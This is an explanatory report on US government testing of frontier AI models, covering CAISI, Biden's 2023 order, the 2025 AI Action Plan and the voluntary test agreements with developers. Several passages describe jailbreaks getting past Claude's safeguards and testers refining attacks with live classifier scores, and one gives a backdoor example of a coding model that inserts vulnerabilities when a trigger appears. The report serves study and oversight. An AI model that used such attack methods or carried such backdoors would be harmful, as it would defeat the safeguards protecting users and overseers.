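# US government testing of frontier AI models for national security since the 2025 AI Action Plan

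## What is government testing of frontier models, and what did the US have before 2025?

In government testing of frontier AI models, government scientists examine the most capable general-purpose AI systems, chiefly to learn whether they could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which has no regulatory powers. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. It tests American models with their developers' consent, an arrangement that predates the current Trump administration.

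A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The models that the institute tested in 2024 were at the frontier then but are far behind it now. Officials needed a more stable term for an order, so they chose "dual-use foundation model", which the law firm Paul, Weiss treats as the formal name for "frontier AI". In the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the term covers a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.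 A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests.

### How a test works

Most government testing measures capability, or what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. In the autumn of 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart (US AISI and UK AISI in documents from that time) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four techniques. Testers asked the model questions and graded its answers, mostly with a second model and a human check. They gave it tasks to carry out as an agent, using software tools over many steps. Scientific experts watched it work and probed its limits. Machine-learning specialists red-teamed its safeguards, meaning they attacked them to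 find faults, using "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

The agent tasks come closest to real misuse. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how these tasks run in their technical report on the Claude test. Software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has tried so far. The model replies with a proposed next action, which the software turns into a command and runs on an isolated virtual computer. The software then adds the result to the record and repeats the cycle until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

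To test hacking ability, the American testers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from public competitions in which the player must find a way into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model that December, they gave every model ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 100 messages per attempt. Their main measure was Pass@10, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. On this measure, o1 solved 45% of the puzzles, compared with an average of 35% on a single attempt. Pass@10 is probably the more relevant measure, since an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked can keep trying.

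Scores like these are better read as a lower bound on what a model can do, because the testers had the models for a limited period, spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, and expected ordinary users to find techniques the testers had missed. The scores are also imprecise. The testers estimated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by √(N − 1), where N is the number of tasks. For a 45% score on 40 pass-or-fail puzzles, the standard error is about eight percentage points.

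### Why a government would test what the developer has tested

Developers run their own safety tests and know their models better than any official does. OpenAI published a long account of its tests on o1, in which it mentioned the two governments' tests only as separate work that the account did not cover. This raises the question of why the government should test the models too.

The best reason for the government to test models itself is that some of the necessary knowledge is secret. Whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is dangerous depends on whether the advice is right, and the people who can judge that may not be free to tell the company. The U.S. government therefore divided the testing in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. The institute would lead unclassified testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cyber agency, would build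 classified tests of whether models could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks, which no company could do for itself because the work draws on restricted data and classified threat information.

Another reason for government testing is independence. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, so it has a conflict of interest when it tests the model's safety itself. A government laboratory has no product to release, but it needs the company's permission to access an unreleased model, which limits its independence.

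A single laboratory could also compare models across companies, which no developer is well placed to do fairly, though the evidence from 2024 weakens this argument. The joint tests measured each new model against others from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But in the Claude test, the evaluators deliberately tuned their agent software to Claude to avoid missing a jump in dangerous ability, and they did not adjust for what each model cost to run. US AISI and UK AISI warned that the exercise "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

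### A test, a duty to report and a licence

Testing, mandatory reporting and licensing are easily confused. A test is an attempt to find something out about a model. A duty to report requires a company to tell the government what it is building and what its own checks have found, but officials might never have access to the model. A licence is permission a company needs before it can sell a product, as with a new drug.

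Before 2025 the United States had government tests of frontier models and a duty to report, but no licensing requirement. In both technical reports, the testers told readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

### The compulsory part: reporting

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. That day, the Department of Commerce described its share of the work under the order as a combination of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures".

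The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the Biden administration set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies developing models above these thresholds had to tell the government their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how those parameters were protected from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

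The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that makers of military equipment would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing them, how reliable they were and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them. The argument is indirect, since it uses a statute for keeping the armed forces supplied to justify asking about bioweapons tests. Still, national security was the legal basis for federal AI oversight well before the Trump administration took it up.

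In practice the reporting duty was light. The bureau sent a mandatory survey to the relevant companies on 26 January 2024. Under a rule it proposed that September, companies would have reported each quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds for models and clusters. The duty was meant to cover the next generation of models, since the bureau said the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

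It also did not require anyone to hand over a model. Until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to share the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Under that wording, a company that had not run these tests did not have to share any results.

### The voluntary part: testing

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the AI Safety Institute in the same week as the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks, but it had no power to require anyone to hand over a model.

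The U.S. AI Safety Institute got access to frontier models through memoranda of understanding, which it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and in return would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda had no legal force.

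Two months later, the October memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers. It again described testing as voluntary. It gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". Testers were to examine risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act autonomously, as well as privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate.

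To bring in the agencies with secret knowledge, the institute set up a taskforce on 20 November 2024 called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, with the institute in the chair:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
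- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its members were to develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Some members soon helped test OpenAI's o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and experts from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with the biology tests.

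The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were the main public product of these arrangements. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the Claude results, published on 19 November 2024, were the first the two institutes had shared from parallel testing before a release. The o1 results followed on 18 December. In the table, "best rival" is the highest-scoring of the older models the testers ran for comparison, some of which came from the same developer.

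| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model looked like a large advance. The clearest improvement was in hacking, where o1 solved 18 of 40 puzzles, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The next best model solved 14. The published figures conflict on a British set of "apprentice"-level hacking tasks. NIST's summary gives o1 a score of 36%, well behind the best rival's 46%, while the technical report gives both models 46%. The copy of o1 that the testers received also had trouble using tools, and they could only partly work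 around the problem.

Claude's results in the biology tests depended heavily on the tools it had. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, Claude without tools scored well below human experts in most categories. When the American testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

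Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers could get past them routinely. NIST noted that other models had shown the same weakness and that developers have further defences against misuse. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but Anthropic was free to release the model regardless and did so on 22 October.

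### The revocation

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked measures. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, saying the order stifled innovation, MeriTalk reported at the time of the repeal.

The revocation removed the instruction behind the reporting duty, which was the only part of the system that had bound the companies. The Defense Production Act stayed in place. Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) notes that two later Biden orders dealing with AI, on data centres and on cybersecurity, also stayed in place. Government testing had never been compulsory, and the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI depended on the companies' consent both before and after the revocation.

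The institute's future was less clear. Trump's order did not name it, and The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that the institute had a legal basis separate from Biden's order but that its survival was uncertain. Trump also told White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. Those under review included the October 2024 memorandum, which had given the institute its leading role in testing.

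## What did the 2025 renaming and the AI Action Plan change?

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would stay inside NIST but become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new list of duties. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

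This was an inaccurate description of the old institute, which never had the power to censor or regulate anyone. The one compulsory duty of the Biden years, reporting, belonged to a different part of the Commerce Department. Lutnick also still gave national security as the reason for most of the new centre's planned work.

### Lutnick's six tasks

The tasks in the statement are a better guide to what changed than the rhetoric around them. The table compares these tasks with the institute's work and instructions before 2025. Its last two rows list older duties that Lutnick left out of his list of tasks.

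| Task in the June 2025 statement | Before 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write security guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Kept, without the word "safety" |
| Sign voluntary agreements and lead unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; unclassified tests for cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks | Kept, with a narrower list of risks |
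| Compare American and adversary AI, and track the adoption of foreign systems | No equivalent | New |
| Look for weaknesses, hidden behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No equivalent | New |
| Coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The TRAINS taskforce | Kept |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure US dominance of AI standards | Close work with the British institute | New |
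| (none) | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Dropped |
| (none) | Attention to privacy, discrimination and free expression | Dropped |

Testing of American models hardly changed. As under the October 2024 memorandum, the centre was to be the main contact for AI developers and lead unclassified tests, and American companies could still refuse to take part.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" was new. Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which were in the 2024 memorandum. The memorandum also covered models that act autonomously, which Lutnick did not mention. The department did not define "demonstrable", and the scope of the centre's testing depends heavily on how strictly officials read the word. On a strict reading, a risk is demonstrable only once someone has shown it, so testers would look only for dangers already on record. A loose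 reading would include any risk that a test could reveal. The centre could then still study whether a model deceives its operators, since researchers can build a test for deception. The words "such as" before the three examples support the loose reading.

Two of the new tasks concern foreign systems. The first is to compare American models with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. This is closer to market intelligence than to safety testing, since a Chinese model can be popular without being dangerous.

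The centre's second task is to look for vulnerabilities in adversaries' models, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a coding model might write secure code unless a request mentions a certain company, in which case it inserts a vulnerability. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so failing to find a backdoor is only weak evidence that there isn't one. In December 2025, six months after Lutnick gave CAISI this task, NIST still listed "the feasibility of backdoor detection" among the questions the centre was assessing.

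Opposing foreign regulation fits poorly with the centre's other tasks. A centre that also speaks for American companies abroad, and that Lutnick expected to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, has some stake in those companies' success. This weakens one argument for a government tester, which is that it has nothing to sell. The centre nevertheless continued to work with foreign testers. NIST's news list of December 2026 includes a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute and a set of key practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

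Most of what Lutnick dropped had to do with social harms. Biden's revoked order had covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption as well as security, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Dropping these topics changed the institute's stated mission more than its testing, since its published 2024 tests had not measured bias or privacy.

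### A new name or new priorities?

Some observers thought little had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted the move away from the word "safety" but found the centre's primary role "more or less the same". According to the article, guidelines, voluntary standards, agreements with companies, model tests and work with other agencies had all carried over. It described the renaming as one of several cases in which the new administration had continued Biden-era activities under different rhetoric.

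Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, was the most safety-minded group to comment early, and it also stressed continuity. In its published reaction, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and took it as a sign of bipartisan support. He said lawmakers now had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". The group added that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun under the first Trump administration. An advocate who wanted the centre to survive had good reason to present it as Trump's own project, so this reaction is weak evidence that nothing had changed.

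Paulo Carvao took the opposite view in an opinion piece a month later, arguing that the renaming marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (Carvao, 2025). Carvao relies largely on officials' language, on the premise that how they describe an institution reflects how they understand its purpose.

Later descriptions of the centre's work give each side something. In January 2026 the staff of the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as a hub of technical expertise that "tests and evaluates the most advanced American and foreign AI models". Apart from the word "foreign", that would have fitted the old institute. Two months later, in a presentation by the centre's chief of staff, NIST gave CAISI five focus areas:

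- supporting the spread of AI through the US economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition between the US and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Testing an American model for dangerous abilities can fit under "secure deployment" but has no heading of its own. Three of the five areas concern other countries.

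After the June 2025 renaming, American developers still dealt with the same agency, on the same terms and about much the same dangers, but the centre's staff now also had to watch Chinese rivals and argue against foreign rules. The centre later renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

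### The Action Plan's case for testing

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme describes the plan as "a policy agenda" of nearly a hundred federal actions. The plan presents its measures as "recommended policy actions". It is neither a statute nor an executive order, so agencies that carry them out must use powers and money they already have.

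The passage on testing, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins by saying that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks to national security. It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, a longer list than Lutnick's. The reason it gives for testing American models in particular is that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its models "are likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

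On this argument, testing an American model helps forecast what rivals' models will be able to do. If a new American model can find flaws in a power grid's software, a hostile state will probably have one that can do the same before long, and the test gives the grid's defenders a head start. Someone who dislikes regulation and worries about China can accept this case for testing, because it treats the American company as a source of warning. The same test could also show that criminals might misuse the American model itself. The administration gave less weight to that use of testing, although the passage lists homeland security alongside national defence as a reason to understand the risks. The forecasting argument also depends on American models being ahead. If a rival caught up, its models would have to be tested directly, and it would have no obligation to help.

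The AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI is also to lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Federal agencies, including CAISI, are to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions are to build tests for national-security risks and keep them up to date.

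The instruction on American models is looser than Biden's. The October 2024 memorandum set a minimum number of models to test before release and a deadline for doing so. The 2025 plan sets neither, and it does not specify whether testing should come before or after release. It also has no procedure for a bad result. If CAISI found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the plan would not require the developer to delay the release or CAISI to tell the public.

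### Seventeen taskings

ExecutiveGov reported, citing a NIST notice of 19 December 2025, that CAISI was expanding to deliver on the plan's "seventeen specific taskings". Counting every recommended action in the plan that names CAISI gives the same total, with seven in the first pillar, on innovation, five in the second, on infrastructure, and five in the third, on diplomacy and security. But one sentence, on building and updating national-security tests, appears word for word in both the testing and biosecurity passages, so there are 16 distinct actions.

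The number also hides how much CAISI's part varies from one action to the next.

- **CAISI leads or hosts four:** the tests of frontier models for security risks, the tests of adversaries' systems for hidden weaknesses, the tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and a meeting on evaluation at least twice a year.
- **It shares the lead on four:** guidelines for agencies that test AI themselves, protection of American developers from hackers and disloyal insiders, technical standards for high-security data centres, and standards for teams that respond to AI incidents.
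- **It helps with the rest:** intelligence on foreign frontier projects, a military research programme, a hackathon, a centre for sharing information on AI threats, an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance, the government's incident playbooks, recruitment, and the twice-listed work on building tests.

In the playbooks, CAISI is only one of the bodies that agencies' security chiefs should consult. The number 17 therefore shows that the administration had chosen CAISI as the government's general adviser on AI security, with testing American frontier models as one of its many duties.

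NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* shows how the duties overlap. It presents CAISI's security work with the two companies as part of the task of protecting American developers from threats such as malicious hackers. The same scientists might probe the same model for weaknesses under either duty, but here the purpose is to protect the company.

### Chinese models

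The plan discusses Chinese models in two places. The passage on testing covers security, specifically vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence. The passage on free speech, in the first pillar, assigns CAISI to check frontier models from China "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Freedom of expression had been among the subjects of the 2024 memorandum, and the plan made it a test for Chinese systems.

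The free-speech passage also allows CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", but the testing passage has no such line about American models. The difference makes sense if CAISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, since a company is less likely to share an unreleased model when the results might embarrass it. CAISI does not need a Chinese developer's consent to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Still, the public can expect to read more about the faults of foreign models than about those of the American models that most Americans use.

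The plan's free-speech passage did recommend one new condition for American developers, which was that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government the same month. A company that didn't want federal contracts could ignore the condition, but it was still firmer than anything in the plan about weapons or hacking. The plan did not require companies to let CAISI test their models before selling to the government. The same passage also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

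### Evaluation, interpretability and control

The plan's first pillar has a passage on building an "evaluations ecosystem", which covers the supply of good AI tests in general, well beyond national security. NIST and CAISI were to publish guidelines for federal agencies to use in evaluating AI systems for their own purposes. NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies were to develop the science of measuring AI. The Energy Department and the foundation were also to invest in testbeds, secure settings where researchers can try out systems under realistic conditions, in fields such as farming, transport and health care. NIST's consortium of outside organisations was to work on new measurement techniques.

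One sentence in this passage points towards compulsory testing. The administration wrote that, over time, "regulators should explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. A medical device regulator, for instance, could ask for test results as evidence that an AI system complies with the law, and would need no new statute to do so. But the sentence sets no deadline and names no regulator. The surrounding text is about reliability in regulated industries, so a general-purpose model that belongs to no regulated industry would probably not be covered.

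In March 2025 the Center for Data Innovation (2025), a free-market think tank that wanted rapid adoption to be the cornerstone of the plan, recommended that the institute write frameworks for evaluating models after deployment, set up national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and release its testing tools as open source. The White House adopted evaluation guidelines and channels for sharing information on threats, but no national incident database. The think tank and Americans for Responsible Innovation both saw a use for a federal testing body, but the think tank wanted it to supply tools and data for models already in use, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted it to have more authority.

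The plan comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers in its passage on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability means working out why a model produced a given output. Control means keeping a system within set limits even if it does not behave as its makers intended, and adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. The administration conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that their behaviour is therefore hard to predict.

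The plan called for a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. Several departments and universities were also to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. The stated purpose was to let the United States use AI more fully in defence, since an army cannot rely on a system whose mistakes it cannot foresee. The research could also help people who worry about losing control of AI, because the technical problem is largely the same. The plan commits no money to the programme and places no duty on the companies whose models the researchers would study.

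### Where the plan does compel

The plan's biosecurity passage would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use DNA suppliers with robust screening. Laboratories can order custom strands of DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone with help from an AI model might order the parts of a dangerous virus. A careful supplier screens each order against known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The government was to create ways to enforce the requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House science office would also bring suppliers and agencies together to share data on suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one company could not go to the next.

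The administration was willing to compel laboratories to do more than vouch for themselves when they bought DNA, but for frontier models it relied on the developers' cooperation. One reason may be that the government funds much biological research and can attach conditions to its grants, whereas frontier developers raise their money privately. However, the government does buy AI from those developers, and the administration was ready to use its purchases as leverage against political bias.

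| Item in the plan | Who acts | Must a developer do anything? | New money or legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests of frontier models | CAISI, with weapons and cyber experts from other agencies | No | None |
| Tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship | CAISI | No | None |
| Tests of adversaries' systems for backdoors and influence | CAISI, with national security agencies | No | None |
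| Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | No | None |
| Testbeds | Energy Department, National Science Foundation | No | Investment, with no sum given |
| Interpretability, control and robustness research | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | No | A programme, with no sum given |
| Screening of DNA orders | Research institutions with federal funding | No, unless it receives such funding | Enforcement, by means still to be created |
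| Freedom from ideological bias | Federal buyers | Only to win federal contracts | The government's buying power |

### Testing beside export controls

The White House's online outline of *America's AI Action Plan* lists the testing of frontier models under the third pillar, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", and general work on evaluation under the first, which covers innovation. On paper at least, the plan treats testing an American company's model for dangerous abilities as part of foreign policy. Testing is the sixth of the third pillar's seven headings. The first two cover exporting American AI to allies and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies, and the next three cover export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad.

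The export-control passages are much more forceful than the one on testing. The administration wanted to stop adversaries from obtaining advanced computing power and proposed several ways to tighten the limits:

- exploring the use of features on chips that verify their location, to keep them out of countries of concern
- monitoring buyers more closely where there is a high risk that chips will be diverted
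- controlling the components of chip-making machines, many of which could still be sold freely although the major machines could not
- pressing allies to adopt the same controls, if necessary with tariffs or with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology

The plan does not require a domestic licence to train or release a frontier model, and the administration wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan also contains no replacement for the duty to report large training runs and computing clusters under Biden's order, which the administration said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It proposes steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones.

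Without a reporting duty, CAISI learns of a forthcoming model only if the developer chooses to mention it, and it cannot ask to examine a model it does not know about. Officials who followed the plan could know more about where a chip had gone in a third country than about what an American company was training.

### The second renaming

The centre changed its name again after Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name also lists innovation before standards, which the order did not require.

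The order defines "superintelligence" far more broadly than the AI industry, which usually uses the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities in nearly every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This would include a program that recommends films. The centre now uses "SI systems" to mean the same technology as before.

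Under the order, statutes, regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording until someone amends them, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). On that reading, the centre's agreements with developers did not change.

Its tasks did not change either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page as of 24 November 2026, lists Lutnick's six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that it names "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner on standards. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* page already had that change in April, months before the order. The November page keeps the phrase "demonstrable risks" and its three examples, but the centre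 seems to interpret the phrase loosely, since the page also features research on cheating in tests of AI agents.

The centre continued its work under the new name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. The centre also issued practices to prepare for incidents during model training and evaluation, a subject related to the plan's passages on incident response.

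Agencies have applied the new vocabulary unevenly. NIST's general AI page, online since 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* by the day after the order. In late November, however, the centre's page still used the term "AI evaluations" to introduce a blog post. Giella found both terms in use at the State and Energy Departments, although Trump had called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

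The order could still have legal effects because it requires Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", which may change the present definition of AI. Lawyers at Wiley expect the proposal to affect several laws, including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. A narrower or wider definition could change what the centre has authority to study, but only if Congress passes it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has guaranteed that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for frontier language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it, not for AI in general.

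## How does a voluntary test of an American model work?

A test of an American model begins with an agreement, which the developer is free to refuse. The developer gives government scientists access to the model, often before its release. They set it tasks, attack its safeguards and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides what to change and when to release the model, because CAISI has no power to delay or stop the release.

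### The agreements

By May 2026 five companies had agreed to such tests. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing partnerships. Those were the 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson called them "ongoing", with updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

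Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from NIST's short announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It leaves out much of the information needed to judge how strong the arrangement is.

| Question | Answer in the May 2026 announcement |
|---|---|
| When can CAISI test a model? | Before its public release and afterwards |
| Which version does it get? | "Frequently" one with reduced or removed safeguards |
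| Who does the testing? | CAISI, and evaluators from other agencies may take part |
| Can the tests be classified? | Yes |
| What should follow from a test? | Shared information and "voluntary product improvements" |
| How long before release must CAISI get the model? | No mention |
| Which of a company's models are included? | No mention |
| What happens after a bad result? | No mention |
| Will CAISI publish the results? | No mention |

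Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives a little more detail about the company's own agreement. Microsoft and NIST planned to improve methods of adversarial assessment, which means probing a system for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways it can fail. They would develop shared datasets and procedures for this work, so Microsoft would help to write methods that CAISI could later use on Microsoft's models. Testers benefit from developers' knowledge of how to get the best performance out of their own systems, but the arrangement makes the testers less independent.

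About a week after the announcement, the Commerce Department removed it from its website without explanation. *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, a Next Web article based on Reuters' reporting, says the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's general page, which did not give the terms. It reports no sign that the department had cancelled the tests. Copies of the text survive, including one that NIST emailed to subscribers. The removal is still odd, because the announcement was the government's main public account of what it had agreed with five of the country's largest AI developers.

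In the same announcement, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the number down by company or type of test. If CAISI counts a hacking test and a biology test of the same model separately, it could have tested far fewer than 40 models.

Very little of this work is public. Since the June 2025 renaming, NIST's list of CAISI news has included evaluations of models from three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai) but none of an American model. The two joint reports from 2024 remain the fullest official accounts of tests on American models. Information about later tests comes mainly from what the developers have chosen to publish.

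### What the developer hands over

The version of a model that testers receive can matter as much as when they receive it. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so testers need a version that will try to answer. Testing that version also gives a fair indication of what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing.

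Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this access most fully. Anthropic gave the American and British testers a range of model versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The unprotected versions also helped them measure the model's abilities and score how harmful an answer was.

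Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited content. The testers could see live scores from its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Someone who can see these scores knows how close a failed attempt came, and can improve it much faster than an outside attacker, who learns only whether an attempt worked.

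OpenAI gave the British institute similar access for work on biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The British testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts. OpenAI described CAISI's access more briefly. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and used it to learn how the system was built.

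Government testers have deep access, inside knowledge and no fear of a ban. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have these advantages and would find some of the failures much harder to discover, so a successful attack by the testers may exaggerate the danger from outsiders. But if the testers try hard and fail, that is much better evidence of safety than an ordinary hacker's failure.

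### The testers and the setting

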